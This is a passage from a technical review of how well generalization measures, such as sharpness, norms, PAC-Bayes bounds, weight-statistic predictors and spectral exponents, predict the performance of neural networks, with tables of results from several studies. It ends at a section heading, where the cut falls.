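The table gives results for some of the main measures on CIFAR-10. A positive number means that the gap tends to be larger when the measure is higher, as the theories behind most of these measures predict.

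| Measure | Overall tau | Ψ | ψ for dropout | ψ for depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 | −0.909 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | −0.833 | 0.526 |
| Overall weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | −0.516 | 0.330 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.934 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | −0.076 | 0.546 |
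| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 | 0.816 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 | 0.824 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 | 0.141 |

The best measure, a sharpness measure, depends on how much one can change the weights, relative to their size, before the training error rises to about 10%. Its Ψ of 0.516 means it ordered about 76% of the pairs within groups correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues scored the true gap after adding random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Compared with the sharpness measure, this noisy gap had a slightly lower Ψ (0.487) but a much higher overall tau (0.714). Networks in the same group tend to have similar gaps, so errors of this size reorder them more often than they reorder networks from the whole collection.

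Most norms predicted the gap poorly, most clearly when dropout varied. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, but it also increased the weight norm and the distance from initialization, so both measures wrongly predicted a larger gap. The distance was still misleading among networks trained without weight decay. The bound from spectral norms was negatively correlated with the gap for every hyperparameter. The path norm was the exception, with a positive correlation for all seven hyperparameters.

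Jiang and colleagues also scored rules of thumb, such as "a deeper network has a smaller gap" and "a higher learning rate gives a smaller gap". Each rule applies only to its own hyperparameter, and the scores range from 0.969 for dropout to −0.055 for the choice of optimizer. Using all seven rules together would give a Ψ of about 0.59, the average of the seven scores. This is higher than the Ψ of the best sharpness measure, and the rules require no access to the weights. But the rules come from long experience with networks like these, and they can't be used to pick the better of two networks when different rules favor different networks. Sharpness was clearly more informative than the rules only for the choice of optimizer, and slightly more informative for width.

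### Worst cases instead of averages

Averaging over groups can hide a measure's failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory of generalization should be judged by its weakest part, so a measure's results should be summarized by the worst case.

They compare pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depth 2 and depth 3 with everything else equal, and call each pair of settings an environment. They train ten networks with each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of those pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. It is the average of ½[1 − sgn(G′ − G) × sgn(C′ − C)], where G and G′ are the two networks' generalization gaps and C and C′ are their values of the measure. Each term is 0 when the signs agree and 1 when they disagree.

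Suppose a measure has a sign-error of 0 in nine environments and 1 in the tenth. The average is 0.1, which corresponds to an excellent Ψ of 0.8. But a researcher working in the tenth environment would get the wrong answer for every pair. The robust sign-error is the highest value in any environment, so here it is 1.

Dziugaite and colleagues applied this test to 24 measures and about 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. No measure did better than a coin flip by this standard. Each had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that it was always wrong in at least one environment.

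The maximum is a harsh summary, since a measure that fails in one environment out of thousands gets the same score as one that fails in all of them. The results for each hyperparameter are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, but some bounds based on Frobenius norms rose with more data, mainly in shallow and narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found a similar problem through a separate analysis. Many measures failed in most environments when depth changed. One PAC-Bayes measure worked when depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5, and nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.

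Before scoring, Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments in which the difference between the generalization gaps was too small to distinguish from noise in the test set. Only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained, which made width almost untestable. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out such noise, so some of their scores partly reflect chance.

The two experiments also gave different results about which measures work for which hyperparameters. In Jiang and colleagues' networks, sharpness predicted the effect of the learning rate well (ψ above 0.7), while distance from initialization and the spectral bound predicted it in the wrong direction. In Dziugaite and colleagues' networks, norm-based measures were the best for the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance at predicting the effect of depth, even on average. The ranges of hyperparameters differed,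 and most of the earlier networks used dropout while the later ones did not. These ordinary differences were enough to change the ranking, so a measure's score depends as much on the networks tested as on the measure itself. In both experiments, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average, and products of spectral norms did poorly.

Dziugaite and colleagues think a measure can be useful even if it does not track generalization under every conceivable change. Their example is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Its weight norm appears in a valid bound on its error, because small weights mean a wide margin between the classes. Doubling the weights after training would double the norm without changing any prediction, so the norm is informative only about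 weights that this algorithm produces. Requiring measures to be causal would rule out this norm, which Dziugaite and colleagues think would be a mistake.

### The 2020 competition

Researchers who test measures on networks they trained themselves can adjust the measures, even unintentionally, until they fit those networks. A competition with hidden networks makes this harder. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which contestants submitted a program that received a trained network and its training data. The program returned a single number that was supposed to be higher for networks with larger generalization gaps.

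The competition had eight tasks, each a collection of convolutional networks trained on one image dataset. Contestants could download two of the tasks and received daily scores on two more. The organizers based the final ranking on the other four, which covered pictures of flowers, pets, clothing and the CIFAR-10 objects. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly.

The score was conditional mutual information, which Jiang and colleagues had introduced alongside Ψ. It is based on pairs of networks. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing which network has the higher value of the measure reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap. It is 0 if the measure is right for half the pairs, about 0.19 of the maximum if it is right for 75%, and about 0.53 if it is right for 90%. To reduce confounding, the organizers sorted the networks into groups that share certain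 hyperparameters, such as depth and learning rate, and averaged the information within groups. A measure that only detects depth gets no credit when all the networks in a group have the same depth. The organizers repeated this for different choices of hyperparameters and kept the lowest result.

This score ignores the direction of a measure's predictions. A measure that is wrong for every pair gets a perfect score, because the right answer is always the opposite of its prediction. Anyone using such a measure on new networks would still have to find out whether to reverse its predictions.

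*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists the top three teams' scores on six of the eight tasks. The scores are given here on a scale where 100 is perfect. A score of 25 corresponds to ordering about 79% of pairs correctly, if the accuracy is the same in every group.

| Method | VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | NiN, SVHN | CINIC-10, with batch norm | CINIC-10, without | VGG-like, clothing | NiN, CIFAR-10 |
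|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team: class clusters and margins | 25 | 22 | 32 | 16 | 9 | 26 |
| First team: margin on blended images | 1 | 47 | 43 | 35 | 1 | 21 |
| First team: margin on augmented images | 16 | 48 | 47 | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| Second team: robustness to augmentation | 53 | 21 | 58 | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Third team: last hidden layer on blended images | 6 | 6 | 15 | 11 | 16 | 2 |
| Synthetic images from a GAN | 63 | 35 | 53 | 54 | 30 | 34 |

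(VGG-like and NiN, short for Network in Network, are two convolutional designs. CINIC-10 is another set of small photographs.)

One of the first team's measures is how tightly the activations for each class cluster together. The other measures in these entries are based on how the network responds to altered training images. The first and third teams blended pairs of images, a technique called mixup. The second team flipped images, erased parts of them or changed their colours, and measured how well the network performed on them. None of the entries uses a weight norm or a measure of sharpness.

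Zhang and colleagues extended this idea by training a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images resembling its training data, on each task's training set. They estimated the generalization gap by subtracting the classifier's accuracy on the synthetic images from its training accuracy. This estimate beat all three teams on four of the six tasks they tested. They left out the flowers and pets tasks because GANs train poorly on small datasets with uneven classes.

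A plausible reason for these results is that flipped or synthetic images approximate the new images on which the generalization gap is defined. Measures based on them capture roughly the right kind of error more directly than a weight norm, which is a property thought to produce such errors. They were still unreliable across tasks. The margin on blended images scored 47 on house numbers but 1 on one of the CIFAR-10 collections. The competition's networks have since been used to test other proposed measures, including some based on the spectra of weight matrices.

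### Corrupted and perturbed images

All these tests used new images from the same source as the training data, but deployed networks often receive lower-quality images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the measures that work on ordinary test images still work on degraded ones. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10: a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer ResNet and a Network in Network. They computed 40 measures on the original data and compared them with the generalization gap on ordinary test images, on corrupted copies, and on sequences in which an image is gradually perturbed.

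The table gives the average grouped correlation for five of the six families of measures. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary test images and the second is for corrupted ones.

| Family | Three-layer network | ResNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 0.054, 0.034 | 0.126, 0.101 | −0.016, 0.172 |
| Gradient statistics | 0.006, 0.043 | 0.064, 0.108 | −0.086, 0.237 |
| Calibration | −0.005, 0.044 | 0.062, 0.092 | −0.016, 0.355 |
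| Information criteria | −0.031, 0.026 | 0.007, 0.062 | −0.085, 0.133 |
| Norms and margins | −0.055, 0.002 | 0.070, 0.029 | −0.048, −0.037 |

A network is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the Network in Network architecture, calibration measures were useless for ordinary images but were the best family of measures for corrupted ones. In the other two architectures, they remained weak. A researcher who had chosen measures by testing them on ordinary images would have discarded calibration.

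Nakai and colleagues define the gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images, which may explain part of the improvement. They trained every network for 100 passes instead of to a fixed loss, so the networks could differ in how well they fit the training data. A poor fit lowers training accuracy, which by itself makes the gap smaller, and a calibration measure computed on the training data is likely to reflect that poor fit. When they replaced training accuracy with accuracy on ordinary test images, the correlations were generally weaker, though several remained.

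Nakai and colleagues also calculated sign-errors. For the Network in Network on corrupted images, many measures were close to chance or worse when the learning rate changed, but considerably better when weight decay changed. Whether a measure works therefore depends on which setting the user is adjusting.

Their last test is the closest to practical use. They used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of trained networks. The score is how far the chosen network's gap on degraded images lies above the smallest gap in the set, as a fraction of the range from smallest to largest. If the gaps run from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 22.6, the score is 0.13. A sharpness measure weighted by the distance from initialization scored 0.132, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input image scored 0.135, and random choice scored 0.394.

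Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on held-out ordinary images scored 0.178. The 95% interval for this score (0.111 to 0.255) overlaps with that for sharpness (0.084 to 0.188), so it is uncertain whether the internal measures are better than a plain validation set. The comparison also somewhat favours the internal measures, because the target is a small gap, while validation accuracy selects for good performance. The ranking applies to networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a threshold that Nakai and colleagues had not fixed in advance.

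### Predictors trained on weight statistics

Most of the measures in these comparisons began with an idea about what good generalization looks like inside a network. Researchers can also fit a statistical model to find patterns without starting from such an idea. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 convolutional networks on four image datasets and made a dataset in which each example is one network, labeled with its test accuracy.

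Unterthiner and colleagues used tiny networks of 4,970 parameters, with three convolutional layers of 16 units and an output layer. They reduced each layer's weights to their mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and quartiles. They then trained a regression model to predict a network's accuracy from these few dozen numbers, so the prediction didn't require any images or running the network.

The predictions reached an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Unterthiner and colleagues also found that a predictor could rank networks whose dataset or architecture was missing from its own training collection. These results are much better than any of the 40 measures had achieved, but the task is different. The target is accuracy instead of the gap, and the collection includes networks of widely varying quality. A barely trained network has low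 accuracy and almost no gap. Its weights also look barely trained, so a predictor can estimate accuracy fairly well by recognizing how far training has progressed.

Confounding is harder to deal with here than for a single formula, because weights carry traces of the hyperparameters, especially the initialization method, and a regression model will use any trace that improves its predictions. For example, if a high learning rate lowers accuracy and also widens the distribution of weights, the model can learn to detect the learning rate. It could then reach a high R² over a whole collection without measuring what the networks have learned. Scoring the predictor only within groups of networks that share hyperparameters could reveal this, as could comparing it with a model that is given the hyperparameters but not the weights.

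The predictor is also not invariant, because rescaling the layers changes the variances and percentiles it uses. Like the raw norms, it can still work on the weights that ordinary training produces.

### From prediction to intervention

Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They measured generalization by the agent's average reward in environments it had never encountered. They used two simple games: Minigrid, a maze, and CoinRun, in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin.

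A predictor using the layer statistics correlated with the true score at 0.885 in Minigrid and 0.568 in CoinRun, which means it explained about 78% and 32% of the variance. A convolutional network given the raw weights as an image did better in Minigrid (0.941) but worse in CoinRun (0.423). The useful statistics came from all three layers of the agent in Minigrid, but only from the second and third in CoinRun. One would expect more overlap if the statistics measured a general property of networks that generalize.

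Moulin and colleagues then added the predictor's output to the training loss, so that the optimizer adjusted the agent's weights to raise the predicted score as well as the reward. They froze the predictor so that training could not change it. In both games, 30 agents trained this way got a higher average reward in new environments than 30 trained normally.

A causal claim needs this kind of intervention, and the result is positive, but it doesn't show that the predictor had found the cause of good generalization. The added term rewards particular variances and percentiles of the weights, so it acts as a form of regularization, and ordinary weight decay might have helped as much. Moulin and colleagues also tried several strengths for the term and kept the one that improved generalization most. Comparing the term with an equally well-tuned weight penalty would separate the two explanations.

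### Asking the network instead of reading its weights

The same split between reading weights and observing behaviour that appeared in the competition has returned among trained predictors. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, compared methods that take the weights as input with methods that run the network on a set of chosen inputs and learn from the responses. These probe inputs are not test images. Training adjusts them until the responses are as informative as possible. (They are also different from the probes that researchers train to read facts from activations.)

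The table gives Kendall's tau between predicted and true test accuracy. The last column shows results for HiddenProbe, Sarangi and colleagues' own method, which records the activations of every layer as well as the output.

| Collection of networks | Best method using weights | Outputs on probe inputs | All layers on probe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.965 |
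| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, varied architectures | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| Transformers, MNIST digits | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.920 |
| Transformers, news articles | 0.914 | 0.885 | 0.916 |

Unterthiner and colleagues' layer statistics had a tau of 0.881 and 0.841 on the two collections of transformers. This is impressive for such a crude description, though every other method in the table did better. The advantage of probe inputs was largest for varied architectures, where the same position in the list of weights can have different meanings in different networks. For transformers, the best methods using weights did almost as well as those using probe inputs, and on news articles the difference of 0.002 is within the margin of error. Outputs alone were worse than weights in three of the five collections, so the internal activations contribute something.

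Predictions from outputs alone pass the invariance test automatically. Adding hidden activations gives up part of that guarantee, because rescaling changes them.

Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, 2q + 1 typical probe inputs are enough to determine the function of a network with q parameters. A network with 4,970 parameters would need 9,941 inputs by this formula, but their experiments on the number of probes used between 16 and 256. For ReLU networks, no finite number is enough. A network with three hidden units can produce a narrow spike between any two neighbouring probe inputs, so two networks can give identical responses to every probe and still differ elsewhere. With enough randomly drawn probes, networks that agree on all of them are very likely to be similar on average. This guarantee is weaker but covers the usual case.

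Both kinds of predictor need a large collection of networks whose accuracy has already been measured on test data. A new network trained on the same dataset can be tested directly on those test data, so a predictor is most useful where no test data exist, such as on a new dataset. Its reliability there depends on how closely the new networks resemble the ones it learned from.

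## The spectrum of weight matrices and model quality

Unlike the predictor that Unterthiner and colleagues trained, a formula derived from theory would not need a collection of tested networks, and anyone could apply it to a downloaded network whose training and test data are secret. The most prominent data-free measures, which are computed from the weights alone, describe the spectrum of each weight matrix, meaning the eigenvalues that measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Engineers already use these measures to set learning rates for individual layers and to decide how much to prune from each layer of a language model.

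### From a weight matrix to its eigenvalues

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. The square root of each eigenvalue of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped), is the factor by which the layer stretches an input in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). Then WᵀW has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The layer triples the length of an input in the direction (1, 1) and leaves the length of an input in the direction (1, −1) unchanged. The eigenvalues add up to 10, the sum of the squared weights, so the spectrum (the set of eigenvalues) shows how this sum is divided among directions.

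Random weights have a known spectrum. Suppose W has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². As the matrix grows, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N fill the interval from σ²(1 − √(M/N))² to σ²(1 + √(M/N))², and their density follows the Marchenko-Pastur curve. With σ = 1 and four times as many rows as columns, the interval runs from 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 in a large matrix of this shape would be strong evidence that the weights are not independent. Training usually starts from independent random weights, so such an outlier suggests that training has changed the layer.

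### Fitting the tail

In large, well-trained networks, the upper part of the spectrum usually stretches beyond a few outliers into a long tail that the Marchenko-Pastur curve doesn't fit, according to *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025). Martin and Hinrichs fit a power law to this tail, so that the density of eigenvalues above a cutoff λ_min is proportional to λ^−α, where α (alpha) is called the spectral exponent. If α is 2, each doubling of λ divides the density by 4, and if α is 6, it divides the density by 64. A low alpha therefore means a heavy tail, with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest.

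The standard estimate from the n eigenvalues at or above the cutoff is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 with a cutoff of 1, the logarithms of the eigenvalues' ratios to the cutoff are 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which add up to 4.16. The estimate of alpha is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96. Raising the cutoff to 2 leaves three eigenvalues. The logarithms of their ratios to the new cutoff add up to 2.08, and alpha becomes 2.44. With a cutoff of 4, alpha is 3.89.

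Software normally tries every possible cutoff and keeps the one that gives the smallest maximum gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. Martin and Hinrichs show a layer of a standard image classifier for which two quite different cutoffs fit almost equally well, and say such cases are not uncommon. Even with the right cutoff, the standard error of alpha is roughly (α − 1)/√n for n eigenvalues, so an alpha of 4 estimated from 25 eigenvalues has a standard error of about 0.6.

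### The healthy range

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed heavy-tailed self-regularization, the theory behind alpha. In their account, training gradually builds correlations from the data into the weights, and these correlations produce the heavy tail. Layers with an alpha between 2 and 6 are well trained. An alpha above 6 suggests an undertrained layer that is still close to random, and one below 2 suggests overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs consider an alpha of exactly 2 ideal. They report that 80–90% of the layers in large, well-trained networks fall between 2 and 6, and that the best public networks rarely have layers below 2.

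The limits of the range come from an analogy with random matrices whose entries have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a density that falls as 1/x^(μ+1). The entries have infinite variance if μ is below 2. In an infinitely large matrix, α = μ/2 + 1, so μ = 2 gives α = 2 and μ = 4 gives α = 3. In matrices of realistic size, the fitted α is higher, and for μ between 2 and 4 it can range from 2 to 6, depending strongly on the ratio of rows to columns. The upper limit of 6 is therefore a rough allowance for matrix size, and some researchers use 4 instead. The analogy also applies only to the eigenvalues, because the individual weights of trained networks don't have heavy-tailed distributions.

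Martin and Hinrichs try to give this account a foundation in statistical physics. They use a classic model in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher, treat the trained layer as the teacher, and average over students to get a formula for the layer's contribution to accuracy. The derivation gives a second condition for an ideal layer, that its tail eigenvalues, suitably normalized, multiply to 1. In a small three-layer network and in large public ones, layers with an alpha near 2 also nearly met this condition. This agreement is weak support by Campbell and Fiske's standard, because alpha and the product are both computed from the same few eigenvalues.

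### Public models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested weight norms and spectral measures on hundreds of pretrained models. One spectral measure, α̂ (alpha-hat), multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the result over layers. Weight norms correlated well with published test accuracy among well-trained models but often could not distinguish them from poorly trained ones. Martin and colleagues concluded that spectral measures can also reveal defects that accuracy figures miss.

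The correlations depend on which version of the weights is used. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) recomputed them for the original weights of three families of ImageNet classifiers (ResNet, VGG and DenseNet), and for eight families with the weights that the torchvision software library offered in May 2026. The table gives Spearman correlations with test accuracy. A negative correlation means that models with higher values of a metric tend to have lower accuracy, as the theory predicts for alpha and α̂.

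| Measure | Original weights, three families | Original weights, ResNets only | 2026 weights, eight families | 2026 weights, ResNets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.54 | −0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| α̂ | −0.87 | −1.00 | 0.53 | −0.20 |
| Squared weight norm | −0.88 | −1.00 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Largest eigenvalue | −0.89 | −1.00 | 0.35 | −0.20 |

On the original weights, α̂ was an excellent predictor of model quality, but so was the plain weight norm, and alpha alone correlated with quality in the wrong direction across all three families. On the 2026 weights, no measure in the table worked as expected. The change across whole collections could be due to the different families, but the ResNets are the same five architectures in both cases, and the main difference is how they were trained. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have since optimized these networks so heavily that the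 old measures no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

### Simpson's paradox in the competition networks

*Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin, 2021) used networks from the 2020 competition to examine why α̂ had worked. It split α̂ into a scale measure, based on the size of the largest eigenvalue, and a shape measure, alpha. Scale worked well over the whole collection but could fail among networks of the same depth with different regularization settings. Shape worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when depths were mixed.

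This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Four hypothetical networks show the same pattern.

| Network | Alpha | Log of largest eigenvalue | α̂ | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, weak regularization | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Shallow, strong regularization | 2.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 10% |
| Deep, weak regularization | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6% |
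| Deep, strong regularization | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.85 | 4% |

The scale measure orders the four pairs with different depths correctly and the two pairs with the same depth wrongly, so its Kendall's tau with test error is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Alpha does the reverse, so its tau is −0.33. Their product orders all six pairs correctly. Alpha is therefore useful for tuning the regularization of a shallow network but misleading for choosing between depths, and the opposite is true of scale.

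The pattern also fits the original ResNets, which differ mainly in depth and which scale ranked perfectly while alpha did not. But the product α̂ succeeds in the table only because the invented numbers make the difference in scale between depths larger than the opposing difference in alpha.

### A free energy for the last layer

Wilson and colleagues sought to replace these empirical measures with one derived from Bayesian statistics. They calculate how probable the training targets would be, given the features computed by the earlier layers, if the final layer's weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution. The negative logarithm of this probability is a free energy, which should be low when the features are good.

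Calculating it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues prove that the final-layer weights are enough if the network fits its targets exactly, using the smallest final-layer weights that can do so. The proof is for squared error, whereas most classifiers and language models use cross-entropy. For a network with m outputs and final-layer weights W, the formula is

F = (r/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) ln det(WᵀW) + ½ ln(2π/r),

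where Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, det is their product and r sets how strongly the bell curve favours small weights. (They write λ for r.) The first term rises with the average eigenvalue, so large weights count against the network. The second rises when some eigenvalues are close to zero, which happens when the final layer barely uses some directions. Shrinking all the weights lowers the first term but raises the second.

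To compare finished networks, they set r for each one to m/Tr(WᵀW), the value that minimizes F. F is then a constant, about 1.42, plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the means are 3.75 and 2.83, and F is about 1.56. Four eigenvalues of 3.75 would give 1.42, the lowest possible value, and eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 12 would give 1.77.

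With r set this way, a more uneven spectrum gives a worse score, which is odd for a theory meant to explain why heavy tails are good. Wilson and colleagues also model the spectrum with a family of heavy-tailed curves and find that the free energy is lowest in the limit where the curve becomes the Marchenko-Pastur curve of random weights. They argue that trained networks never reach this limit because random weights can't fit a complex training set. F is therefore informative only among networks already known to fit their data. In an experiment with shuffled labels, its absolute value did not separate trained networks from untrained ones.

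Among the torchvision classifiers in the eight families, F had a Spearman correlation of −0.71 with test accuracy. For six Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage was −0.66. For six of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was −0.77.

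The result for classifiers is much better than anything in the earlier table, but the evidence from language models is weak. With six models, an unrelated measure would reach −0.66 or lower by chance about one time in eleven, and −0.77 or lower about one time in twenty. Larger models in such families are also usually more accurate, so parameter count alone would probably have ranked them at least as well. Wilson and colleagues also point out that the version of F they used for language models isn't strictly comparable between models with different numbers of final features, and that number generally changes with model size.

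The −0.71 correlation also excludes two kinds of classifier for which F failed. The correlation was 0.14 for vision transformers. It was 0.00 for networks that apply dropout just before the final layer, and 0.81 within the VGG family, strongly in the wrong direction. The original collection, where F had a correlation of 0.48 and the older measures did far better, included VGG networks. Wilson and colleagues offer plausible reasons for both failures; for example, dropout may stop correlations from forming in the final layer. But they identified the networks to exclude by comparing F with test accuracy, so someone with a new architecture and no test data would not know whether F would work for it.

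### A parameter that uses the test data

Wilson and colleagues also tracked F while training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data. F fell and then rose again as the network overfitted, and its correlations with the test loss were above 0.9. A data-free measure that could do this would be very useful for deciding when to stop training.

For these curves, though, they fixed r at the number of columns in the weight matrix divided by the squared norm the matrix had when test error was lowest. Choosing r separately at each point, without the test data, gave a very poor correlation.

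A short calculation shows why the choice matters so much. If the spectrum changes in size but not in shape, F depends on the average eigenvalue a through ra/2 − ½ ln a. This expression is lowest when a = 1/r, which is the average eigenvalue when test error is lowest. Suppose a falls steadily from 4 to 1 during training and test error is lowest at a = 2. Then r = 0.5, and the expression falls from 0.31 to 0.15 before rising to 0.25. If test error were lowest at a = 3 instead, r would be 1/3 and the expression would be lowest at a = 3. Any layer whose weights shrink steadily would therefore produce a U-shaped curve with its minimum where test error is lowest.

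The match between the theoretically optimal spectrum and the lowest test error in these experiments therefore isn't independent evidence for the theory. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they have to tune r afterwards for vision models and say that predicting it in advance is an important next step.

Language models did not have this problem. For Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the correlations with test loss were 0.986 and 0.965, and both ways of choosing r worked. But a language model's test loss tends to fall for most of training, so any quantity that changes steadily, including the number of steps, would correlate with it. The choice of matrix also matters, since the attention matrices in most layers of Pythia-12B gave a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

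### Replacing trained layers

*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tested alpha by changing a network's weights while trying to preserve its behaviour. The test relied on an earlier finding that some layers of a trained network are robust, meaning that undoing their training doesn't reduce accuracy much, while others are critical.

They trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST. The average test accuracy was 96.8%, and each layer's average alpha was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the healthy range. They then replaced one layer at a time with either its initial values or new random values from the same distribution. The table gives the average change in test accuracy in percentage points.

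| Layer replaced | Its own initial values | New random values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 | −86.9 |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 (output) | −7.0 | −86.8 |

Both kinds of replacement produced widely varying alpha values, mostly far above 6. The values were similar whether accuracy fell by 1.4 points or by 87, and the rank correlation between alpha and accuracy was about −0.05.

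No measure based on eigenvalues could have done better here, because initial weights and new random weights come from the same distribution and so have similar spectra. They differ in the directions that the layer stretches, and the rest of the network has adapted only to the directions of the initial weights. When Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the new random weights the plus and minus signs of the initial ones, the network regained part of the lost accuracy. More generally, rotating a weight matrix at random keeps every eigenvalue but usually ruins the network.

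Larger networks gave similar results. In a vision transformer, randomizing the first matrix of an attention layer lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%, and the randomized matrix had an average alpha of 18. In GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, the same change lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 43.6%, and the average alpha was 23.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also looked for untrained layers with a healthy alpha. Of 10,000 random layers with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, 17% had an alpha between 2 and 6. The share was 6% for a convolutional layer of ResNet-34 and 8% for a vision transformer layer. These false alarms are a problem for methods that treat each layer according to its alpha. They are less of a problem for judging whole networks, since five independent layers would all fall in the range only about once in 8,000 tries. Defenders of the theory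 could also reply that one should check whether the Marchenko-Pastur curve fits better, as it should for random weights, before calculating alpha.

### How strong is the replacement test?

Replacing a layer is a weaker test than applying an exact symmetry, because it changes the network's function. Even in the best case, layer 4 of the MNIST networks, the altered network's predictions matched the original's on only about 97% of test images, and its test loss was 0.32 higher. A defender of alpha could therefore argue that alpha changed because the function did.

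Alpha can change even when the function a ReLU network computes does not. Rescaling whole layers can change norm-based measures without changing the function, but Mason-Williams and colleagues note that alpha stays the same, because every eigenvalue of a layer changes by the same factor and the formula uses only their ratios. However, each hidden unit can also be rescaled by its own factor, and this can change alpha. If a layer connects each of four inputs to its own hidden unit, with weights 1, √2, 2 and √8, the eigenvalues are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and alpha is 1.96. Multiplying the incoming weights by 1, √2, 2 and √8 and dividing the outgoing weights by the same numbers leaves the network's function exactly the same, but the eigenvalues become 1, 4, 16 and 64, and alpha falls to 1.48. Dividing the incoming weights by those numbers and multiplying the outgoing weights by them would instead make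 all the eigenvalues equal and the estimate infinite.

Alpha therefore fails the invariance test, as raw norms and sharpness do, but it could still correlate with the generalization gap among trained networks.

The replacement test also provides better evidence about individual layers than about whole networks. When randomizing a layer of GPT-2 Large raises that layer's alpha to 23, alpha correctly indicates that the layer is untrained. The network still works because it hardly needed that layer. Many uses of the theory average alpha over all layers, and because GPT-2 Large has 145 layers, the average rises only from about 4.0 to 4.1. Accuracy also changes little, so the average behaves as a valid measure of the whole network should.

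The average alpha can also be healthy when a network is badly damaged, so it can't be used to rule out damage. ResNet-34 has 37 layers with an average alpha of 3.4 and an accuracy of 73.3%. Randomizing the first convolution in one of its blocks lowers accuracy to about 2.5% and gives that layer an alpha of about 23, but the network's average rises only to roughly 3.9, which is still well within the healthy range.

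The replacement test and the symmetry don't refute a trend within a model family. Nobody releases networks with a randomized layer, and correlations across such networks don't show whether alpha or α̂ ranks five normally trained ResNets correctly. The best evidence against the trend comes from Wilson and colleagues, who set out to explain why spectra predict quality. In their results, the correlation between α̂ and accuracy among ResNets weakened from −1.00 to −0.20 when developers replaced the weights with better ones. A trend that depends on the training recipe can help compare models from one developer and period, but it needs checking against test data whenever the recipe changes.

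### Training with a chosen spectrum

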